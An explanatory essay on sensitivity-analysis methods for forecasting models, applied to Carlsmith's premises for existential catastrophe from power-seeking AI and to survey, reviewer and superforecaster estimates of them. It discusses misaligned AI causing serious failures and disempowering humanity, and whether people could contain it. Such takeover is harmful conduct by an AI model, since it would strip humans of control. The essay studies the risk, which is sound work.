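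According to American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension*, the ball fills about 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 52% in three, leaving the corners empty. Each further dimension doubles the number of corners, and the ball's share shrinks very fast.

| Inputs | Corners | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0025 |
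| 33 | 8.6 billion | 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |

With six inputs, as in Carlsmith's argument, 92% of the combinations lie outside the ball, and with 33, practically all do. Even these figures understate how much the method misses, because its runs lie on a few straight lines through the centre and leave the rest of the ball empty. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the ball's share "a very generous upper bound".

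The argument shows where the runs are, but whether anything surprising happens elsewhere depends on the model. In UABDivulga, Saltelli describes a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for particular combinations of inputs. One-at-a-time runs would never find the explosion. In a model that only adds its inputs together, nothing surprising happens in the corners, and 67 runs would be enough for 33 inputs.

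### When one-at-a-time analysis is good enough

Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis for linear models, in which each unit of an input changes the output by a fixed amount. Of the papers they reviewed, 61% clearly used nonlinear models, and they could confirm that the model was linear in only 7%.

For the swings themselves to be accurate, the model only has to be additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input. These effects may be curved. An input's swing is then the same whatever values the other inputs take, so neither interactions nor the choice of baseline can distort the chart. If the model is only roughly additive within the chosen ranges, the chart is roughly right. The runs from both ends are an easy way to check this. If an input has nearly the same effect from the baseline as from the alternative, interactions matter little between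 those two cases.

A tornado chart can still miss a curved effect, because it shows the output only at the two ends of each input's range. Suppose the risk is highest when two AI developers are level and falls when either pulls ahead. If the input is one developer's lead over the other, from two years behind to two years ahead, both ends give a similarly low risk and the bar is very short. A spiderplot shows the curve because it draws the output as a line over each input's whole range. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends often using both charts, because the tornado can summarise many inputs and the spiderplot shows more about a few.

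Carlsmith's model multiplies its premises together, so taking logarithms makes it additive. In practice, the analyst divides the result at the high end of a premise's range by the result at the low end instead of subtracting. Moving disempowerment across its range multiplies the risk by 7.5, whatever the other premises are. The factors for the rest are 4.7 for alignment difficulty, 2.1 for serious failure, 1.8 for feasibility, 1.4 for incentives and 1.2 for the catastrophe premise. The order is the same as before, but it no longer depends on the choice of central values. Multiplying all six factors together gives the whole span from 0.2% to 38%, a factor of about 210.

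I would use this version alongside the ordinary chart for any multi-premise risk model. But it treats a rise from 0.1% to 1% as equal to a rise from 1% to 10%, although the second adds ten times as much risk. Like the ordinary chart, it also only restates the ranges, though as ratios.

No such change of scale makes a typical takeoff model additive, because feedback loops can make the effect of one parameter depend on many others. A tornado chart is useful as a first look and for catching mistakes, such as a parameter that moves the date in the wrong direction. To rank the parameters, the analyst has to vary them together.

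## Global sensitivity analysis

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, each over its whole distribution, and divides the variation in the output among them. It captures the interactions between inputs that a tornado chart misses, and its results do not depend on a baseline. The most common method measures variation as variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues trace the method to chemists in the early 1970s (*Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, 2008). The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' later generalised it, and analysts call the resulting shares of variance Sobol' indices.

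### Shares of the variance

In the one-line model of AI progress, the number of years to a milestone is *g* / (*h* + *a*). Suppose an analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation over the original ranges of the gap *g* and hardware growth *h*, plots each result against *g*, and cuts the plot into thin vertical slices, so that *g* hardly varies within each. The analyst then averages the results in each slice. If the averages differ a lot between slices, *g* matters. The first-order index of *g* is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all the results.

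The index is 0.78 for *g* and 0.20 for *h*. The remaining 0.02 comes from their interaction, because faster hardware growth saves more years when the gap is large.

For any output *Y* and input *X*<sub>i</sub>, the first-order index is

*S*<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[*Y* | *X*<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(*Y*)

Here E[*Y* | *X*<sub>i</sub>] is the mean of *Y* within a slice, where *X*<sub>i</sub> is known and everything else still varies. *S*<sub>i</sub> is also the share of the variance that learning the true value of *X*<sub>i</sub> would remove on average, which makes it the right measure for factor prioritisation.

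The total-order index starts from the opposite case, in which somebody has learned every input except *X*<sub>i</sub>. It is the share of the variance that would remain:

*T*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − Var(E[*Y* | all but *X*<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(*Y*)

The total-order index of *X*<sub>i</sub> includes every interaction that involves *X*<sub>i</sub>. The total-order indices are 0.80 for the gap and 0.22 for hardware growth, and they add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the two. Factor fixing requires an input's total-order index to be close to zero.

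A full decomposition has a term for every combination of inputs, so six inputs give 63 terms and 33 give 8.6 billion. Analysts therefore usually report just *S*<sub>i</sub> and *T*<sub>i</sub> for each input. They can also calculate an index for a group of inputs or for the choice of model. Group indices are useful to scenario writers because an axis such as "hardware progress" usually covers several parameters, and it may be that none of them ranks high by itself.

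Neither index shows the direction of an effect, so a scenario writer who uses an input as an axis still has to look at the plot to see which end of its range leads to an earlier milestone.

### Estimating the shares

Saltelli and colleagues' procedure for *k* inputs works roughly as follows. Steps 4 and 5 use simple versions of the formulas.

1. Draw *N* random combinations of input values and write them in a table, A, with one row per combination and one column per input. Draw another *N* for a second table, B.
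2. Run the model on every row of both tables.
3. For each input, copy table B, replace that input's column with the one from table A, and run the model on every row of the copy.
4. Compare the results from the copy with those from A. Matching rows share only the value of *X*<sub>i</sub>, so the correlation between the two sets of results estimates *S*<sub>i</sub>.
5. Compare the results from the copy with those from B. Matching rows differ only in *X*<sub>i</sub>. Half the average squared difference between them, divided by the variance of the output, estimates *T*<sub>i</sub>.

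The two tables take 2*N* runs and the copies take *kN*, so the total is *N*(*k* + 2). With *N* = 1,000, that is 8,000 runs for six inputs and 35,000 for 33. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight formulas for the total-order index on randomly generated models. Jansen's formula, used in step 5, was among the most accurate for both ranking the inputs and estimating the indices.

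First-order indices take less computation to estimate, because the slicing method can estimate them from any large random sample of runs. A scenario writer can therefore use runs that a modelling team has already published, without having the model.

### Morris screening for slow models

If each run takes a minute, 35,000 runs take 24 days. Morris screening gives a rougher answer much sooner by repeating a one-at-a-time analysis from many random starting points. From each starting point, the analyst moves every input once by a fixed step, one after another, keeping the earlier changes in place. Dividing the change in output at each move by the step gives an elementary effect. With *r* starting points and *k* inputs, this takes *r*(*k* + 1) runs, so ten starting points and 33 inputs need 340 runs, or less than six hours.

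The analyst summarises each input's elementary effects with two numbers. The first is the average of their absolute values, which measures the input's overall influence. Without absolute values, the effects of an input that raises the risk from some starting points and lowers it from others could cancel out. The second is the standard deviation of the original effects. If it is small, the input has about the same effect everywhere. If it is large, the input's effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs, but the standard deviation doesn't show which of these is the case.

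Morris used three or four starting points, according to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), and later researchers have used 10 to 50. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a variance-based analysis with 12 inputs needs 14,000 or more model runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening.

Screening is best used to decide which inputs to leave out of the scenario axes. Saltelli and colleagues find that an input with a low average effect is unlikely to be influential by another measure, so it can go into the background shared by all scenarios. Screening is less suitable for choosing between the leading inputs, because it doesn't give shares of the variance and their ranking can depend on chance when there are few starting points.

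### Exact shares for a product

A multi-premise risk model multiplies its inputs together, so if the inputs are independent, its sensitivity indices have exact formulas and require no sampling. Let *Y* be the product of the inputs, and let input *X*<sub>i</sub> have mean *m*<sub>i</sub>, variance *v*<sub>i</sub> and squared coefficient of variation *c*<sub>i</sub> = *v*<sub>i</sub> / *m*<sub>i</sub>². Let *M* be the product of the means and *P* the product of all the terms (1 + *c*<sub>j</sub>).

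Because the inputs are independent, the mean of *Y* is *M*. The mean of *X*<sub>j</sub>² is *m*<sub>j</sub>²(1 + *c*<sub>j</sub>), so the mean of *Y*² is *M*²*P*. Subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var(*Y*) = *M*²(*P* − 1)

If *X*<sub>i</sub> is known, the mean of *Y* becomes *X*<sub>i</sub> × *M* / *m*<sub>i</sub>. As *X*<sub>i</sub> varies, this has variance *M*²*c*<sub>i</sub>, and therefore

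*S*<sub>i</sub> = *c*<sub>i</sub> / (*P* − 1)

If everything except *X*<sub>i</sub> is known, the mean of *Y* is *m*<sub>i</sub> times the product of the other inputs. Its variance is *M*²(*P* / (1 + *c*<sub>i</sub>) − 1). Dividing by Var(*Y*) and subtracting the result from 1 gives

*T*<sub>i</sub> = *c*<sub>i</sub> × (product of the other terms 1 + *c*<sub>j</sub>) / (*P* − 1)

In an exercise by Saltelli and colleagues, two inputs have means of 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 3 and 2, so *c*<sub>1</sub> = 9, *c*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *P* = 20. The formulas give first-order indices of 9/19 and 1/19, which leaves 9/19 for the interaction. These values match the book's.

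The table applies the formulas to Carlsmith's six premises. It uses the illustrative ranges from the tornado chart and treats all values within a range as equally likely.

| Premise | *c*<sub>i</sub> | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.195 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.140 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Serious failure | 0.043 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Feasibility | 0.027 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
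| Incentives | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Catastrophe | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The order is the same as in the tornado chart. When a model multiplies its inputs, both indices always rank them by *c*<sub>i</sub>, which depends only on each input's own distribution, so the ranking reflects the analyst's beliefs, as the chart's bars do.

Unlike the chart, the indices show how much of the variance a set of axes covers. Learning both disempowerment and alignment difficulty would remove 76% of the variance on average, the sum of their first-order shares and the interaction between them. Adding serious failure as a third axis would raise this to 89%. A scenario writer can weigh that gain against the work of writing eight scenarios instead of four.

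### How the ranking depends on the scale

Taking the logarithm of the output can reverse the ranking of the inputs, even though the model and the beliefs about its inputs stay the same. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI system to go wrong, with probability *X*<sub>1</sub>, and people then to fail to contain it, with probability *X*<sub>2</sub>. An analyst gives *X*<sub>1</sub> an 80% chance of being 0.1 and a 20% chance of being 0.9. *X*<sub>2</sub> has an 80% chance of being 0.9 and, because a very good safeguard might exist, a 20% chance of being 0.01. The risk is the product *X*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub>, which has four possible values.

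| | No good safeguard (*X*<sub>2</sub> = 0.9) | Good safeguard (*X*<sub>2</sub> = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| AI unlikely to go wrong (*X*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1) | 9% | 0.1% |
| AI likely to go wrong (*X*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9) | 81% | 0.9% |

The squared coefficients of variation are 1.51 and 0.24, so *P* is 3.13. The first-order index is therefore 0.71 for *X*<sub>1</sub> and 0.11 for *X*<sub>2</sub>, and the rest of the variance is due to interaction.

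On a log scale, the product becomes a sum and the interaction disappears. *X*<sub>1</sub> changes the risk by a factor of 9 and *X*<sub>2</sub> by a factor of 90, and both have the same 80–20 split between their two values. Their shares of the variance are therefore proportional to (ln 9)² and (ln 90)², which gives 0.19 for *X*<sub>1</sub> and 0.81 for *X*<sub>2</sub>.

The probability scale compares inputs by how many percentage points they would move the risk, and the log scale by how much they would multiply or divide it. Learning *X*<sub>1</sub> would put the average risk at either 7% or 65%, which is the larger difference in percentage points, whereas learning *X*<sub>2</sub> would put it at either 23% or 0.3%, which is the larger ratio. Expected harm is proportional to probability, so the probability scale suits an organisation that wants to know where most of the danger lies, while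 the log scale suits one that wants to know what could make the risk a hundred times smaller.

The log scale has a drawback when some results are tiny. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, studied models of radioactive waste leaking from underground stores. He objects that logarithms give a thousandfold change the same weight at a harmless dose as at a dangerous one, and are undefined at zero. One of his alternatives replaces the result *y* with log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *y*/*a*), where *a* is a threshold between low and high results. This scale is nearly linear well below the threshold and nearly logarithmic well above it. In one of his models, the speed at which salt closes in around the waste ranked first for most of the simulated period on the original scale. On the new scale, the initial permeability of a seal ranked first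 instead.

The threshold matters too. The next table applies several scales to the two-input example, including yes-or-no outputs.

| Output | *X*<sub>1</sub> alone | *X*<sub>2</sub> alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Logarithm | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Becker's scale, threshold 1% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Becker's scale, threshold 10% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
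| Whether the risk exceeds 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the risk exceeds 10% | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Analysts sometimes take logarithms of a model's output only because the sensitivity estimates then stabilize after fewer runs. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues confirm in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* (2014) that transforming the output can have this effect, but warn that some measures may then lead to wrong conclusions about the original output. Sobol' indices are among these measures. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that they stay the same only under changes like converting years to months or counting from a different date. Scenario writers should therefore choose the scale that fits the decision before they see the ranking. If they can't choose between two scales that rank different inputs first, both inputs belong on the shortlist.

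### Measures that use the whole distribution

Some measures give the same answer on the probability and log scales. They compare the distribution of all the results with the distribution that remains once *X*<sub>i</sub> is known. The best-known one, Borgonovo's delta, is half the area between the two density curves, averaged over the possible values of *X*<sub>i</sub>:

δ<sub>i</sub> = ½ E[ ∫ | *f*(*y*) − *f*(*y* | *X*<sub>i</sub>) | d*y* ]

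This measure is 0 if learning the input changes nothing, and its maximum is 1. Another measure, PAWN, uses the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) points out that the user decides whether to take the mean, the median or the maximum of these gaps over the values of *X*<sub>i</sub>.

*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) describes whole-distribution measures as better suited to outputs with several peaks or long tails. AI forecasts often have both. For example, a milestone may never arrive in some runs of a model. The variance of its date is then infinite or undefined, but delta and PAWN still work if "never" is treated as the latest possible result.

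Delta ignores how far apart the results are, though. In the two-input example, both inputs score 0.32, because learning either one rules out two of the four possible results and changes the probabilities of the others in the same way. Delta would be the same if the results were, say, 8% and 10% instead of 0.1% and 81%. PAWN accounts for the order of the results but not the distances between them, and gives *X*<sub>2</sub> a mean gap of 0.32, against 0.26 for *X*<sub>1</sub>. These measures are therefore a useful check on a variance-based ranking, but a poor replacement for it when the size of the risk matters.

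### Monte Carlo filtering

Monte Carlo filtering is a method for factor mapping, the search for inputs that decide which of two groups a run falls into. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* dates the idea to at least 1980, in work in environmental science by Spear and Hornberger. The analyst sorts the runs into the two groups, then compares the values of each input between them. An input whose values differ clearly between the groups helps determine which kind of future occurs. The usual measure of this difference is the Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the input's cumulative distribution curves for the two groups.

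In the one-line model, the two groups could be the runs in which the milestone is more than ten years away and all the others. The Smirnov statistic is then 0.80 for the gap and 0.75 for hardware growth. Hardware growth accounts for only 20% of the variance, but it separates the late runs from the rest nearly as well as the gap does. All the late runs have a gap above 7.5 and hardware growth below 0.4, and a scenario writer can use these ranges directly in a slow-progress scenario.

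Filtering is useful for choosing axes because it shows which input values lead to which future. The same procedure could separate high-risk from low-risk runs of a multi-premise model.

Filtering has three weaknesses. First, it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a conflict breaks out if exactly one of two countries restricts AI, and never otherwise, and each country's choice is a coin toss. Each country restricts AI in half of the runs with a conflict and half of those without. Filtering therefore scores both choices at zero, although together they fully determine the outcome. Their first-order indices are also zero, but their total-order indices are both 1, so total-order indices are worth calculating before dropping an input. Plotting pairs of inputs within each group can also reveal such patterns.

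Another difficulty is that one of the groups may be small. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs of the one-line model are late. Saltelli and colleagues report that in models with more than 20 inputs, often barely more than 5% of runs behave as required. The dividing line may also be arbitrary. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis* criticizes the common practice of splitting the results with no particular critical region in mind. Filtering is most useful when the line has a practical meaning, such as the time a ministry needs to pass a law.

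### Shapley effects for correlated inputs

Sobol' indices become hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose the date of a milestone depends only on algorithmic progress, which has a correlation of 0.8 with hardware spending. If the relationship is linear and both inputs follow bell curves, the first-order index is 1 for algorithmic progress and 0.64 for hardware spending. These shares of the variance add up to 164% because hardware spending helps predict algorithmic progress, even though it has no effect on the date.

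Shapley effects, which come from game theory, divide the overlap among the inputs. If the true values of the inputs were revealed one at a time in a random order, each new value would explain some more of the variance. An input's Shapley effect is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. The effects are never negative and add up to 1. In the example, algorithmic progress gets 0.68 and hardware spending gets 0.32.

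Sensitivity measures that allow for correlated inputs are useful when scenario writers want to know which uncertainties go together. If a risk estimate multiplies the probabilities of three premises, its logarithm is the sum of three terms. When the terms are equally uncertain and independent, each accounts for a third of the variance. If two of them have a correlation of 0.5, those two account for 37.5% each and the third for 25%. The correlated pair then accounts for three quarters of the variance, so their common cause is a strong candidate for a scenario axis.

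But a Shapley effect doesn't show what would happen if an input were changed. In the example, hardware spending has a Shapley effect of almost a third of the total, but a government would not delay the milestone at all by restricting it. An axis chosen this way may describe the futures well and still mislead readers about what they can do.

Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires the variance explained by every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) reduces the computation by using a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. The analyst also has to supply the correlations between inputs. For AI risk and takeoff models these are mostly guesses, so it makes sense to try several values.

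### Sampling error in the ranks

Except where an exact formula exists, all these measures are estimated from random runs, and the ranking of the inputs may change with another set of runs. In an example from Saltelli and colleagues, 7,680 runs of an infectious disease model with four inputs gave an estimate of 1.05 for one total-order index, although no input can account for more than 100% of the variance.

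Iooss and Lemaître (2014) say in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* that estimating a single input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. If the results roughly follow a bell curve and *N* is 1,000, a first-order index of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.03, so an analyst could not confidently rank an input at 0.32 above one at 0.29.

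Long tails make the error larger. In one of Becker's waste models, 25 of the 3,000 runs accounted for half of the variance, so a few unusual draws could determine which input ranked first. A model has the same problem if it gives a small risk of catastrophe in most runs and a very high risk in a few.

Surrogate models add their own error. Iooss and Lemaître fitted a surrogate to 100 runs of a small flood model and compared its sensitivity indices with those from 70 million runs of the flood model itself. All ten indices were within 17% of the values from the larger set of runs, but the inputs ranked second and third by total-order index swapped places.

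An analyst can estimate the uncertainty of the ranks without running the model again by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing rows at random from the existing runs, with repetition, and recalculating the indices each time. For choosing two scenario axes, the useful figure is how often each input ranks in the top two. The order of the lower ranks matters much less, which is why Puy and colleagues mention accuracy scores that give more weight to the top ranks. If the second and third inputs keep changing places, the scenario writer can treat them as tied and pick the one that makes more difference to readers' plans.

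## What the multi-premise risk models show

The ranges in the tornado chart of Carlsmith's argument were only illustrative. Since he published the argument, reviewers, professional forecasters and readers of online forums have given their own probabilities for his premises or close variants of them. These estimates provide real ranges, and two projects have run simulations on them.

### A survey turned into a simulation

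The earlier simulation comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), which a health economist entered under a pseudonym in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for changing its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a broad range of work. It gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its direction.

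Froolow altered Carlsmith's list of premises to fit the fund's question. The estimates assume that AGI exists, so Froolow dropped the feasibility premise and the 2070 deadline. Froolow also added the premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, because the question was about AI that is out of control. The survey then went to readers of three online communities that often discuss AI risk. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

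| Premise, given all those above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
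| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer when asked for the overall risk directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The fifth premise is Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. Froolow often discusses it in terms of containment, because it depends on whether people can contain a power-seeking AI.

The simulation uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to study why humans have found no sign of aliens. Each run picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six premises separately, then multiplies the six answers together. About half of the 5,000 runs gave a result below 3%, and around 5% gave a result of 50% or more. Froolow's headline figure, an average of all the runs, was 1.6%.

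The results bunch at the low end because one low answer can shrink the product by a larger factor than one high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, but changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. Froolow found the same lopsided shape using only the experts' answers, and again using the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to match the fund's 15%. In both cases, 35% to 40% of the runs were below 3%.

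### Which premise separates safe worlds from dangerous ones

Froolow treats each run as a possible world and calls it safe if the risk is below 3% and dangerous if it is above 35%. For each premise, Froolow plots the answers that went into the safe runs against those that went into the dangerous ones. This is Monte Carlo filtering, although Froolow doesn't use the term. Leaving out the runs between 3% and 35% sharpens the contrast, but the comparison then can't show what separates a risk of 2% from one of 10%.

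The two curves for the incentives premise nearly coincide, so knowing the answer would hardly help to tell safe worlds from dangerous ones. The curves for alignment difficulty differ more, since many safe runs but almost no dangerous ones have an answer of 20% or less. Froolow finds that two other premises are the most informative when split by whether the probability that nobody misuses AGI on purpose is below about 60%, and whether the probability of disempowerment is below about 50%.

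The essay sets the first of these aside because a world where somebody orders an AI to kill everyone is not safe, and counts as safe here only because the model covers one kind of catastrophe. That leaves disempowerment as the premise to investigate. The exclusion makes sense for the Future Fund's question, but someone writing scenarios about AI catastrophe in general should keep deliberate misuse on the shortlist.

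Froolow's analysis supports humanity's ability to contain a power-seeking AI as the best way to tell the worlds apart. Froolow gives this answer in the published essay's results section and summary, but gives the difficulty of alignment in the conclusion. In another version of the essay, apparently an earlier draft, the summary and conclusion both give alignment, although the results section already supports containment. Froolow most likely corrected the summary and missed the conclusion.

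It is still a judgement made by looking at curves. The essay gives no Smirnov statistics, and Froolow warns that the plots are easy to misread. Safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by nearly seven to one, so even an answer equally common in both groups comes from a safe run about 87% of the time.

The experts and the other respondents also differed mainly on containment. Replacing the other respondents' estimate for this premise with the experts' 75.9% raises the product of the other respondents' estimates from 18.7% to 24.9%, which covers 6.2 of the 10.9 percentage points between the two groups' products. Changing the premise about deliberate misuse alone adds 2.0 points, and changing any of the others alone adds less than one. Froolow's claim that containment appears to drive almost all of the difference in overall risk is therefore too strong.

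### Objections to the 1.6%

Readers first objected to Froolow's use of the geometric mean of odds to average probabilities. To calculate it for *n* probabilities, one converts each to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Very small probabilities pull this average down a lot.

A reader's example with two coins shows the problem with using the geometric mean of odds. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. You win only if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is how often you would win over many such games. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Anyone relying on it would turn down a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, although the bet gains $5 on average.

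Froolow replied that there are sound reasons to use the geometric mean of odds to combine different people's forecasts, and that no single average can replace the whole distribution. The first point has some support, because the geometric mean of odds has done well in tests on past forecasts. But the runs in the essay represent worlds we might be living in, each with its own probability, and the arithmetic mean is the right average for those.

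The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 runs is 9.65%, compared with the geometric mean of 1.6%. Froolow also calculated the arithmetic mean of the answers to each premise and multiplied the six means, which gave 9.74% without simulation. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, explains that the two arithmetic results agree because, for independent inputs, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain the inputs are. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from where and how Froolow averaged. The 18.7% is the product of six geometric means, while the 1.6% is the geometric mean of 5,000 products.

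The MTAIR project tested this by adding more and more uncertainty around Carlsmith's estimates. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved, because a few very high results offset the many low ones. The project adds that the argument about aliens is different, because the probability that our galaxy contains no other detectable civilisation depends on the low end of the distribution, while the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on the mean.

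A second objection is that the random draws mix answers from different people. Suppose one respondent gives every premise 10% and another gives every premise 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a simulation shuffles their answers, the mean is 2.6%, because most runs include several of the low answers. Froolow accepted that correlation was the essay's biggest limitation and calculated what happens when each respondent's answers stay together.

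| Average | Answers shuffled between respondents | Each respondent's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the columns are not perfectly comparable, but shuffling seems to cut the risk by roughly 30% to 45%, a much smaller effect than the choice of average has. Froolow also found that the premises were modestly correlated, and that merging some of them still left many low-risk worlds.

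When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, the geometric mean of their odds was equivalent to 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% obtained by multiplying each person's answers and averaging the products in the same way. The 18.7% that Froolow saw as consistent with the direct estimate doesn't come from multiplying each person's answers. The AI researcher Nate Soares and Kokotajlo both worried in their reviews of Carlsmith's report that splitting up the risk biases estimates downwards, and the tenfold gap supports that worry. Respondents may have failed to assume that all the earlier premises were true when estimating each one, or their direct estimates may have included routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

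A few low answers also have a large effect on the headline estimate. Ten of the 42 respondents put at least one premise below 10%. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Only the answers on disempowerment still spanned a factor of ten or more, so that premise's high rank does not seem to depend on the extreme answers.

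Finally, critics asked whether survey answers form a distribution of possible worlds. A respondent who is sure that a risk is 50% gives the same answer as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, and the simulation treats them alike. Froolow compared the second case to a house that has a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it. The owner should find out who did the wiring before spending money on precautions. That is good advice when there is a fact to find out, such as who the electrician was, but the spread of answers in a survey shows only that people disagree.

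Only some of these objections affect the ranking of the premises. The choice of average does not affect the filtering, because the filtering compares individual runs. Shuffling affects it by breaking up the answers of consistent optimists and pessimists. Because the ranges come from a survey, the filtering ranks premises by how much respondents disagree about them, which may not match how unsure any one respondent is.

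### What the reviewers' estimates rank first

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a dozen reviewers for their own estimates. The MTAIR project built these estimates into an interactive model in Analytica, a visual modelling program, and let users add their own probabilities with sliders. The reviewers' median risk estimate was 9.15%, according to the article about the model.

The 9.15% is probably a product of medians, not the risk that a typical reviewer would accept. Nine reviewers gave a figure for all six premises, and their products run from 0.00002% to 44%, with a median of 3.5%. Multiplying the nine reviewers' median answer to each premise gives 9.6%, which is close to 9.15%.

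The project also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise, using a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and multiplied random draws from the six distributions. It interprets the result to mean that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. In another graph in the article, the median is below 1%. The actual reviewers were more pessimistic at the high end, with three of the twelve giving an overall risk of 30% or more. Independent draws rarely produce estimates that high, because real pessimists tend to give high answers on every premise. Kokotajlo, for example, gave every premise at least 75%.

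The article doesn't rank the premises by their effect on the risk. Its plots show only that the answers on feasibility are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while those on the final premise cluster near 1. The next table ranks the premises by applying the formulas for a product to the nine complete sets of answers, treating the premises as independent and each reviewer's answer as equally likely.

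| Premise | Share of variance alone | Share on a log scale | Log scale, without one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Serious failure | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Incentives | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A different premise ranks first in each column. Disempowerment ranks first on the probability scale, where interactions account for a third of the variance. Alignment difficulty ranks first on the log scale because the philosopher David Thorstad gave it a probability of 0.1%, while nobody else went below 15%. Without his answers, serious failure ranks first, largely because one anonymous reviewer gave it a probability of 10%.

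Nine reviewers are too few to settle the order. But disempowerment, alignment difficulty and serious failure are the top three in every column, so their answers give reasonable support for a shortlist of those three. The answers give no good reason to prefer any two of the three as axes.

The MTAIR model also lets users combine the risk implied by its premises with what the project calls outside views, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true. Users choose how much weight the outside views get, and no ranking of premises can include this input. If the premises imply a risk of 9% and the outside views imply 1%, the weighted average is 7% when the premises get three times as much weight as the outside views, and 5% when both get equal weight. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give outside views more weight than they get by default.

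### Where superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. They made their estimates alone, then discussed them on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023. The final column shows the product of Carlsmith's estimates when the superforecasters' median replaces his estimate for one premise.

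| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | × 1.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | × 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | × 1.5 |
| Serious failure | 65% | 25% | ÷ 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | ÷ 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | ÷ 2.4 |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.2% | ÷ 25 |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%. But their combined probability for the last three is lower than his by a factor of about 49. The largest difference by far is on disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks AI that has already done more than a trillion dollars of damage has a 40% chance of going on to disempower humanity, while the superforecasters think people would nearly always stop it.

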